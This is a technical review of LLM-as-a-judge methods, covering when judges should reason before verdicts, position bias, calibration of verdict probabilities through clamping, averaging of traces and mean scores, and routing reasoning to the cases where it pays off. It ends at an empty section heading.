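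The training experiments are weaker evidence that the zero-shot phrase helps. When the feedback model produced training labels, its prompt also contained several hand-written comparisons with complete reasoning, so the method was few-shot. A base model produced the direct labels, while a model already trained to be helpful produced the reasoned labels because it wrote better reasoning. The researchers also limited the reasoned probabilities to between 40% and 60%, since they were otherwise close to 0% or 100%. People rated the assistant trained on reasoned labels as slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels, but any of these differences in method could have contributed to that result.

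### MT-Bench and the grading of mathematics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as judge agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The standard prompt called for a short explanation before the verdict. The study did not test verdicts given without an explanation, so it does not show how much the explanation helped.

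GPT-4 was much less reliable on mathematics. The researchers gave it two weak models' answers to 10 questions, in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| What the judge did before its verdict | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Compared the answers and explained | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem, then compared | 6 of 20 |
| Compared the answers with its own separate solution | 3 of 20 |

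All three prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict, so this was not a test of reasoning against no reasoning, even though Zheng and colleagues call the second prompt "chain-of-thought". The judge did better when it worked out its own solution instead of only commenting on the answers it was given.

One of their examples shows how the standard prompt failed. Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. The two proposed answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 began by declaring $295 correct. It then worked out the three subtotals correctly, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. Given the question without the proposed answers, it got $280. The prompt had asked for an explanation first, but the explanation opened with a verdict, and the arithmetic then conformed to it. A prompt should therefore ask for reasoning and specify what that reasoning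 must do.

### G-Eval's evaluation steps

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) also describes its method as chain-of-thought, but its judge did not reason about the text it was scoring. The researchers gave a model a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, and had it write a list of evaluation steps. The steps were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covered them in a logical order, and assign a score. The researchers then included these steps in the prompt for every summary. The prompt ended with a form marked "scores ONLY", so the judge gave each score directly.

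GPT-4's scores had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.514 with these steps and 0.500 without them, across four qualities of a summary. (A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the summaries identically.) The largest gain was for fluency, from 0.403 to 0.455, and the other three gained between 0.009 and 0.018. This is evidence that a more detailed criterion can help slightly, but it does not show whether a judge should reason about each summary before scoring it.

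### Reasoning and detailed instructions in RLAIF

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study comparing AI feedback with human feedback, comes closest of the three to a direct test. The researchers had a judge, PaLM 2 Large, choose between two responses and measured how often its choice matched a person's. In the reasoning version, they first asked the judge to explain which response was better, then added the explanation to the original prompt and read the probabilities of the two options. They also varied the instructions, using either a simple request to pick the better response or detailed guidance like that given to human raters.

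| Prompt | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instructions, direct | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Brief instructions, reasoning first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions, direct | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions and two examples, direct | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed instructions and two examples, reasoning first | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

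With brief instructions, reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks. With detailed instructions, it raised agreement by 0.6 points for summaries and almost nothing for the other two tasks. This may be because detailed instructions already have some of the same effect as reasoning, drawing the judge's attention to the qualities that matter. With two examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points. The best result on that task, 72.1%, came from brief instructions with two examples and no reasoning.

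These effects are small. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, though the differences between prompts are more reliable than that because every prompt was tested on the same comparisons. The choice of model mattered much more. With detailed instructions and reasoning, agreement on summaries was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large and 62.7% for the smallest version.

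Lee and colleagues also tried sampling several explanations and averaging the results, which lowered agreement. But Bai and colleagues reported a small gain, and Wang and colleagues' GPT-4 judge improved from 56.5% with one explanation to 58.7% with three. Because these results conflict, a developer can't be sure that averaging will help.

### Criteria, reference answers and independent solutions

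A clear criterion is useful whether or not the judge reasons. A prompt that only asks which response is better leaves the judge to decide whether accuracy matters more than length or tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends naming qualities such as accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, and having the judge justify its score for each. This recommendation is not an experimental result, and the evidence from G-Eval and RLAIF suggests that the improvement may be small. A written criterion also lets a person who disagrees with a verdict check whether the judge applied it.

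The exact wording may matter less if the developer only needs a ranking. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used two open models to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems under different prompts, averaging 64 scores for each solution. The prompts changed the range of scores, but the rankings stayed very similar, with correlations above 0.9. A developer who accepts every answer scoring 8 or more would therefore need to recheck that threshold after changing the prompt, while one who takes the best of several answers might see little difference.

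Details of the scoring guide can also shift scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested changes to the reference answer, the score labels and the order of the score descriptions. It recommends including an example answer that deserves full marks where one exists, labelling scores with letters or Roman numerals, and listing the descriptions from best to worst.

A reference answer is most useful when a question has a definite solution, because the judge can then compare two answers without solving the problem. The reference needs to be right, since a judge that relies on a wrong one will reject correct answers. If no reliable answer is available, the judge can write its own. The Arena-Hard judge, tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), does this before it analyzes the two responses.

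Having the judge write the reference answer in a separate call, before it sees the proposed answers, is safer. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 solved a problem with the proposed answers already in the prompt, it often made exactly the same mistake as one of them. A separate call prevents this copying but requires another request. In the MT-Bench test, GPT-4 was judging much weaker models. A model that checks its own work is likely to benefit less, because it may make the same mistake both times it solves the problem.

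### Comparing two responses in both orders

A judge comparing two responses may favor one because of its position in the prompt, even when the judge reasons first. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which asked for scores before the explanation, ChatGPT compared its own answers with Vicuna-13B's. It preferred Vicuna's answer on 2.5% of questions when that answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt asked for an explanation first and told the judge to ignore the order, but when the two answers were very similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' study, PaLM 2 Large reasoned first and still chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. The smallest PaLM 2 did so for 56%.

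The usual remedy is to run the prompt twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same response both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two runs, which always gives a preference but can hide a change in the judge's preference between runs. Wang and colleagues averaged scores instead. With six explanations per question, their GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 60.9% of the time when all six were generated with the responses in the same order, and 62.5% when three were generated with each order, at the same cost.

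## Turning a reasoned verdict into a score

A verdict of right or wrong is enough to filter answers, but a developer who wants to send the least certain tenth to a person, or pick the best of several, needs a score for each answer. The token probability of the verdict can serve as that score when the judge answers directly, but when the judge reasons first, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, even if the verdict is wrong.

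### Reading a probability from the verdict

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual calculation for a yes-or-no verdict. At the point in the reply where the verdict belongs, a program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, such as "YES" and "Yes", and does the same for no:

P(yes) = yes tokens ÷ (yes tokens + no tokens)

Suppose the judge gives "YES" a probability of 0.50, "Yes" 0.12 and "NO" 0.30, with the remaining 0.08 going to unrelated tokens. Then P(yes) is 0.62 ÷ 0.92 = 0.67. A program that counted only the all-capitals tokens would get 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.63.

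The written verdict loses most of the information in the judge's probabilities. At temperature zero, a judge writes "yes" whether P(yes) is 0.51 or 0.99. Commercial services may also show only part of the distribution. The service used in *Auditing the Judge* returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so a very improbable verdict could be missing from the list.

### Why reasoning sharpens the verdict

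If the judge reasons first, its overall probability of giving a verdict is a sum over everything it might have written beforehand:

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

Here x is the judging prompt, r is a reasoning trace and v is the verdict. P(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes trace r, and P(v | x, r) is the probability that it gives verdict v after writing it. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses this sum for models that think before answering. It distinguishes the result from the probability of v when the same model answers without a trace, which can differ because reasoning can make another verdict more likely.

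There are too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly. A single run produces one trace and gives only P(v | x, r) for that trace, which is usually near 0 or 1 because the trace already states the verdict. If the reasoning ends with "so the cost is $28 and the proposed answer is wrong", almost any verdict except "WRONG" would contradict it. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the verdict probabilities of reasoning judges as "sharply peaked" once the trace is complete.

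The judge may still be uncertain overall. Another run might produce a trace that reaches the opposite verdict with equal confidence, but a single run doesn't show this.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested how well token probabilities from a single run separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Seven judges reasoned about pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is correct. The AUROC of the maximum token probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, and for five judges it was within 0.07 of chance (0.5).

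### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B in a large batch of similar cases, and A is better in 70% of them. In every case, 70% of the traces the judge might write favor A, regardless of which answer is better. The judge puts the probability that A is better at 0.97 after a trace that favors A and at 0.03 after a trace that favors B.

With one trace per case, there are four possible outcomes:

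| Trace favors | Better answer | Share of cases | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009 |
| A | B | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.97² = 0.9409 |
| B | A | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | (1 − 0.03)² = 0.9409 |
| B | B | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.03² = 0.0009 |

- Accuracy: 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.
- Brier score: 0.58 × 0.0009 + 0.42 × 0.9409 = 0.396.

The judge is right 58% of the time, less than the 70% it would get by always choosing A. Its Brier score is also worse than the 0.25 it would get by reporting 50% every time.

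Now suppose the developer runs the judge many times on each case and averages the probabilities:

- Average probability of A: 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.688.
- Accuracy: 0.70, because 0.688 is above 0.5 and the judge therefore always chooses A.
- Brier score: 0.7 × (1 − 0.688)² + 0.3 × 0.688² = 0.210.

Clamping is a cheaper adjustment. The developer sets limits, such as 0.4 and 0.6, and moves any probability outside them to the nearest limit. With one trace per case, 0.97 becomes 0.6 and 0.03 becomes 0.4:

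- Accuracy: still 0.58, because each probability stays on the same side of 0.5.
- Brier score: 0.58 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.42 × 0.6² = 0.244.

Clamping repairs the confidence but not the choice. This table adds the results for averaging five and fifteen traces:

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 58% | 0.396 |
| One trace, clamped to 0.4–0.6 | 58% | 0.244 |
| Five traces, averaged | 63% | 0.247 |
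| Fifteen traces, averaged | 68% | 0.223 |
| Very many traces, averaged | 70% | 0.210 |

By Brier score alone, clamping one trace looks as good as averaging five. But averaging five also corrects some of the choices.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use an identity that explains the gain from averaging. For a choice between two options, it is:

Brier score of one trace = Brier score of the average + variance between traces

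In the example, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.97 − 0.03)² = 0.186, which is the difference between 0.396 and 0.210. Averaging therefore removes the error that comes from variation between traces, but not any error they share.

Averaging worked well in the example because the share of traces favoring A matched the share of cases in which A was better. If 95% of traces favor A but A is better in only 60% of cases, the average probability of A is 0.923, and averaging improves the Brier score only from 0.386 to 0.344. The judge remains badly overconfident no matter how many runs are averaged.

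### Clamping in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues had to deal with sharpening when they used a model's choices between responses to train a preference model. When the feedback model gave no reasoning, they used its probabilities as labels. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which record only the choice, as 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and their test comparisons supported this.

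With reasoning, a single trace no longer gave the researchers a useful soft label. They could have sampled several traces per comparison, as they did on their test questions, but five for every training comparison would have required more than 900,000 traces. They clamped the probabilities instead. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

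The way preference models learn may explain part of this. A preference model usually turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability with a logistic function. Matching a label of 0.97 requires a difference of about 3.5 points, while matching a label of 0.60 requires only about 0.4. Unclamped labels therefore train the preference model to give the two responses very different scores even when the choice was close, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on those scores.

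The evidence for clamping is largely qualitative. Bai and colleagues list it among strategies that seemed to produce better and more varied responses, but give no figures comparing the limits. They examined the assistant's behavior after training, not whether the judge's confidence matched its accuracy.

The best limits depend on the judge. If nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, clamping gives nearly every verdict the same confidence, and the best value for that confidence is the share of verdicts that are right. In the worked example that share was 58%, so 0.6 was nearly ideal. For a judge that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.97 or 0.03, the Brier score is 0.189 without clamping. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 improve it to 0.160, but limits of 0.4 and 0.6 worsen it to 0.200. A developer therefore needs some cases with known answers to choose the limits.

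Clamping also can't help find the weakest verdicts, because it keeps the probabilities in the same order, except that those past the same limit become tied. Gao and colleagues note a similar problem with temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training. It can correct the overall level of confidence, but it can't repair the ranking when there are only two options.

### Averaging several traces

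*Generative Verifiers* (2024) implements the sum over traces. The verifiers are models trained to write a rationale about a proposed solution and end with "Yes" or "No". The method samples 32 rationales for each solution and averages the probability of "Yes", so an error in one rationale has less effect on the score.

Each reasoning trace pushes the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1, so counting the verdicts gives nearly the same result as averaging their probabilities. If seven of ten traces favor A, the vote share is 0.70, and the average probability in the worked example would be 0.688. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that weighting votes by their probabilities added little, so they used only the counts. Counting also requires no access to token probabilities.

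More votes help only if most traces reach the right verdict. If 60% of the traces on a question are right, a large vote will almost always be right, but if only 40% are, it will almost always be wrong and a single trace would do better. This may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether averaging explanations helps.

Vote shares can also be poorly calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues ran each judge ten times per comparison and used the share of votes as its confidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.208 on questions with a correct answer and 0.226 on human preferences. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge had ECEs of 0.145 and 0.083. The Llama judges tended to be overconfident, as in the example where 95% of traces agreed, while the Qwen judges could be underconfident.

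Radharapu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a judge's internal states whether its verdict is right. It reduced the Llama judge's ECE to 0.025 and 0.047 on the same two kinds of comparison, with about a tenth of the computation of ten runs. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark on which judges are usually right, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, and it did worse than vote shares for most judges. It also requires a set of verdicts already marked right or wrong and access to the judge's internal states, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

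### When the judge can declare a tie

Allowing ties makes votes harder to combine. Dadkhahi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each pair of responses several times, with the order reversed in half the runs. In a factuality test, 53.3% of the pairs were true ties, but majority voting produced ties for only about 6% of the pairs. In a Chinese-to-English translation test, 18.3% of the pairs were true ties, but majority voting produced ties for about 49%.

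A majority vote also ignores the margin. It treats nine votes for A and none for B the same as five for A and four for B. Dadkhahi and colleagues measured the margin as:

margin = ½ × ln[(votes for A + 1) ÷ (votes for B + 1)]

A vote of 5 to 4 gives a margin of 0.09, and a vote of 9 to 0 gives 1.15. A formula fitted to a small set of labelled pairs converts this margin and the share of tied votes into probabilities for A, B and a tie. The final verdict is the one with the lowest expected error, where choosing the wrong response counts as twice as bad as a mistake involving a tie.

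| Test and method | Accuracy with 4 votes (%) | Accuracy with 12 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, majority vote | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Factuality, fitted formula | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics, majority vote | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, fitted formula | 70.9 | 72.3 |

Extra votes improved the fitted results but slightly worsened the majority vote. On most tasks, going beyond 12 votes added little. Most of the formula's improvement came with the first 60 to 80 labelled pairs, and in the two tasks examined most closely, even 20 were enough to beat majority voting by a wide margin.

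A developer should refit the formula after changing the prompt. When Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini three versions of a translation-judging prompt, its share of tied verdicts ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%.

### The mean score and the most likely score

A developer can also avoid sharpening by asking for a score without reasoning. The judge still writes only one number, but it assigns probabilities to the others, and these can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9 and gives these probabilities:

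| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Answer Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.8 |

Both answers have the same most likely score, but X has the higher mean. If the judge reasoned first and then gave 7 a probability close to 1 for both answers, the means would be almost equal too. G-Eval, whose judge also gave scores directly, used this kind of probability-weighted mean.

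In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mode of a judge's score distribution, which is its most likely score, with the mean. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Prometheus-2-7B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without reasoning. The mean did better than the mode in every kind of evaluation they tried.

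Leaving out the reasoning gave better results with the mean in 30 of 40 scoring cases. When the judges scored each RewardBench answer separately on the 1-to-9 scale, omitting it raised average accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the full set of probabilities, which suggests that reasoning lowered accuracy mainly by removing information from the score.

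Their measurements of the spread of those probabilities support this. When GPT-4o scored individual RewardBench answers, the average spread was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Taking the mean adds little when nearly all the probability is on one score.

The small judges were an exception when they had to choose between two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% with reasoning to 33.4% without it. Without reasoning, the model has to compare both answers before it writes its first token. This may be too much for a small model, and the spread of its probabilities is of little use if that comparison is poor.

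Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a direct judgement, which kept its full range of probabilities, with a reasoned judgement from a single trace. Their results are good evidence against taking a fine-grained score from one trace. They did not test whether averaging several traces would beat the mean of the direct judgement.

### Choosing between the methods

The three main options differ greatly in cost. These figures assume that a reasoning trace takes 300 tokens:

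| Method | Output per judgement | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | About 300 tokens | The verdict of that trace, with a probability near 0 or 1 |
| Ten traces, averaged | About 3,000 tokens | How often the judge's traces agree |
| Direct mean score | One token | The judge's uncertainty without reasoning |

One reasoning trace is enough when the developer needs only a verdict, but it is a poor basis for ranking answers or deciding which ones a person should check.

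The direct mean takes the least compute to rank many answers, provided the judge can assess them without working through a problem. A scale of 1 to 9 is convenient because every score is one digit. Some models split "10" into two tokens, and the first is the same "1" that stands for the lowest score. The direct mean is unavailable on models whose reasoning the developer can't turn off, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

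Averaging verdicts over several runs is worth the extra computation when the judge needs to reason and the developer also needs to know how firm the verdict is. Ten votes give a score that moves in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to separate answers of similar quality. If the developer is comparing two responses, half the runs should present them in one order and half in the other.

A developer who can train the judge can also train it to give better probabilities. Gao and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the possible answers after each reasoning trace and trained it to improve their Brier score. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with four models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. At an error rate of 20% among accepted answers, the share of questions the models could accept was 12 to 38 percentage points higher than for models trained only to answer correctly. These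 figures assume the best possible confidence threshold, chosen with the correct answers known. When models checked proposed answers to mathematics problems, the training could improve the ranking of verdicts while lowering their overall accuracy.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many developers can't read token probabilities. *VERDI* (2026) notes that access is becoming less common, and that the probabilities can be uninformative when the judge must reply in JSON. Counting verdicts from several reasoning traces avoids the problem. For a direct score, the developer can run the prompt repeatedly at temperature one and average the numbers. *G-Eval* did this with GPT-4, sampling 20 scores for each text. The replies are short, but each call still processes the full prompt.

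A single written score is a weak substitute because it often produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt received identical scores about 67% of the time. Among four responses, at least two almost always tied for the top score.

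Asking the judge for a direct comparison recovered much of the information lost in separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favored one response, the judge picked that response in 78.5% of direct comparisons. Landesberg also asked the judge to state the probability that A was better than B. The stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities, so a written estimate can sometimes be the better calibrated of the two.

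*VERDI* estimates confidence from the structure of a single trace, which may help when only one reasoned run is practical. In two tests with 500 samples each, it achieved AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.737, against 0.652 and 0.582 for a method that measures agreement between several traces and uses five times the compute. Trace length alone was a much weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.57.

The simplest fallback is to check a sample of verdicts by hand and use the share that are correct as the confidence for all of them. A developer can do this separately for "RIGHT" and "WRONG" verdicts, since a judge may be far more reliable when it rejects an answer than when it accepts one. This gives a realistic average confidence, but it can't show which accepted answers are most likely to be wrong.

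## Choosing which judgements need reasoning

Reasoning makes some verdicts much more accurate, but it slows others down without improving them. The clearest evidence comes from hybrid models, which have a setting that turns their trained reasoning on or off. Researchers can run the same model on the same cases in both modes, so differences between models can't explain the results.

Two studies did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had to pick the better of two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

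Even with reasoning off, the judges wrote more than a verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short explanation before the verdict. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, the 4B model's replies took 18% to 30% as much compute as reading the prompt, far more than a one-letter verdict needs. Both studies therefore measure what long, trained reasoning adds to a brief reply. The gain from adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that otherwise asks for only a verdict could be quite different.

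### Gains by type of task

RewardBench has four categories. Chat covers everyday requests. Chat Hard includes trick cases, such as a fluent response that gets the facts wrong or answers a slightly different question. Safety is mostly about whether the assistant should refuse, and Reasoning consists of mathematics and code. Jayarao and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders. These are the results for the 4B model:

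| Category | Accuracy, reasoning off (%) | Accuracy, reasoning on (%) | Compute, on ÷ off | Extra compute per additional right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.47 | 48 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.87 | 5 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.50 | 14 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.45 | 8 |

The last column divides the extra compute by the gain in accuracy. For Chat this is 0.47 ÷ 0.0098 = 48, so each additional correct verdict takes as much extra compute as 48 judgements with reasoning off. The judge was already right on 95% of Chat cases, which left little to gain. On Chat Hard, reasoning changed a wrong verdict to a right one in 22.5% of cases and a right verdict to a wrong one in 4.0%.

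The compute ratios look low because they include reading the prompt, which takes the same compute with or without reasoning. Writing the reply took 3.6 to 7.3 times as much compute with reasoning on. That range is closer to the increase a developer would see on a bill, since providers usually charge more for output than for input. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that reasoning used about 6 times as many for the 4B and 8B models and 19 times as many for the 1.7B model.

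In their tests, reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. The largest gains came in mathematics and coding. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and it made the judge worse on some of them. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench are college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. A judge can redo a calculation by reasoning, but it usually can't work out a fact it doesn't know. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered questions instead of judging answers.

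The pattern also held outside English. Jayarao and colleagues ran the 4B model on a sample of RewardBench questions in 23 languages. Accuracy on Reasoning rose from 73.3% to 93.6%, while accuracy on Chat stayed at about 94%.

### How reasoning changes a verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared what the judge wrote in each mode. They found that reasoning helps when a verdict depends on checking something. One mathematics problem required finding how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred Response B for its more detailed explanation, although B had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, the judge calculated the answer, which is 8 (there are seven multiples of 7, and 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7), and correctly chose Response A.

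When the difference between two responses is obvious, reasoning uses more compute without improving the judgement. In one comparison, one response attributed Mars's reddish colour to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also bring in considerations that don't matter. On one multiple-choice medical question, the better response chose option D, and the judge picked it with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the judge criticized that response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one for testing vibration sense, and picked the other response.

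This last example is weaker than the other two. The reasoning judge also chose I as the correct option, so its mistake was at least partly a lack of knowledge. The verdict without reasoning had poor grounds and may have been right by chance. That judge accepted three options as correct, and preferred the response because it was more detailed and gave a single answer. One example of each pattern can't show how often reasoning does harm, though the losses on some knowledge and safety questions show that it sometimes does.

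### When the judge is too small

Reasoning helped the 0.6B model a lot on easier material. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% on Chat Hard and from 47.8% to 48.1% on Safety. Jayarao and colleagues describe the last two results as worse than choosing at random.

These figures are probably below 50% because some replies gave no verdict in the required format. With reasoning on, this happened in 7.0% of the model's Chat Hard replies and 4.3% of its Safety replies. If the researchers counted these as errors, the model was right on about 50% of the rest, which is what guessing would achieve. Either way, a judge this small is no use for hard comparisons, even with reasoning.

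The 1.7B model fell in between. Reasoning raised its accuracy on Chat Hard from 46.6% to 60.1% but left Safety unchanged at about 72%.

### Consistency under bias

Reasoning also made the 4B judge less sensitive to details that should not affect its verdict. Jayarao and colleagues changed such details and measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. When they swapped the order of the responses, average consistency was 83.4% with reasoning off and 91.3% with it on. When they used a model to pad the worse response with redundant sentences, consistency was 73.9% with reasoning off and 83.5% with it on.

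Most of the improvement in consistency when the answers were swapped came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76.4% without reasoning to 96.4% with it. On Chat, it was 95.3% both with and without reasoning. On Chat Hard, the reasoning judge still changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs when the order changed, so a developer should run hard comparisons in both orders even with reasoning on.

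Reasoning did not protect against every influence. When the researchers added a line naming the supposed writer of a response, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, consistency on Chat Hard fell slightly with reasoning on, from 85.7% to 83.7%. High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### Rubrics and other alternatives to reasoning

A developer could spend the extra compute on a better prompt instead. Jayarao and colleagues tried several additions with reasoning off, including a rubric (a written list of what to check), a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and seven worked examples. These are some of the results for the 4B model:

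| Method | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Compute relative to the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–8.7 |
| Three verdicts combined | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning on | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

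Reasoning did best on Chat Hard and on mathematics and code. Giving the judge a reference answer came closest to matching it. Combining three of the judge's verdicts barely helped, presumably because the judge kept making the same mistakes.

On Safety, the rubric did much better than reasoning and used less compute. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation is that safety judgements depend on a policy, which a rubric can turn into a checklist. This is plausible, because a judge can't work out by reasoning alone which requests a company wants its assistant to refuse.

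But the 95.3% figure probably overstates how well a rubric would work in practice. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each group of test questions, and the safety rubrics included whether the assistant should refuse (yes for dangerous requests, no for harmless requests that models often reject). A developer grading real conversations wouldn't know this in advance, and deciding whether a request deserves a refusal is often the hardest part of the judgement.

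Rubrics also help only if the judge is capable enough. On Safety, the rubric raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5% but lowered the 0.6B model's from 47.8% to 44.0%. The published comparison has no results for a rubric and reasoning together. Lee and colleagues' experiments with detailed instructions suggest that the benefits of rubrics and reasoning partly overlap, so the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the two.

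### Using reasoning only where it pays

If reasoning helps only some cases, a developer can save money by leaving it off for the rest. The simplest way is to decide by type of task. Suppose 80% of a developer's cases resemble Chat and 20% resemble the mathematics and code in RewardBench. The 4B model's figures then give:

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 91.5 | 1.00 |
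| Reason only on mathematics and code | 95.3 | 1.29 |
| Always reason | 96.1 | 1.67 |

Reasoning only on mathematics and code provides over 80% of the gain for less than half of the extra compute.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a router, to make this decision for each case. The router receives a numerical representation of the question and both responses. They trained it on 40,000 pairs that the judge had assessed in both modes, with a record of which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. The router learned to choose modes that maximise accuracy while keeping average token use within a budget. Since new cases may differ from the training data, the method also gives extra weight in training to cases that the router handles badly. In the main benchmark tests, a case with a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as one with a right verdict. An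 optional adjustment gives extra weight to cases that use many tokens, which reduces the risk of exceeding the token budget.

They also tested the router on two 8B models built on Llama, one of which had further training in reasoning:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| Choose at random | 75.0 | 2.88 |
| Router | 80.4 | 2.45 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 |

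The router matched the accuracy of reasoning on every judgement at about 60% of the cost. It could do slightly better because the non-reasoning model was right in some cases where the reasoning model was wrong.

Asking the judge itself whether it needs to reason doesn't work. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models this before each judgement, the models chose reasoning more than 99% of the time. A router avoids this problem but needs thousands of cases with known answers, so a rule based on the type of task is more practical for most developers.

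### Training a judge to reason

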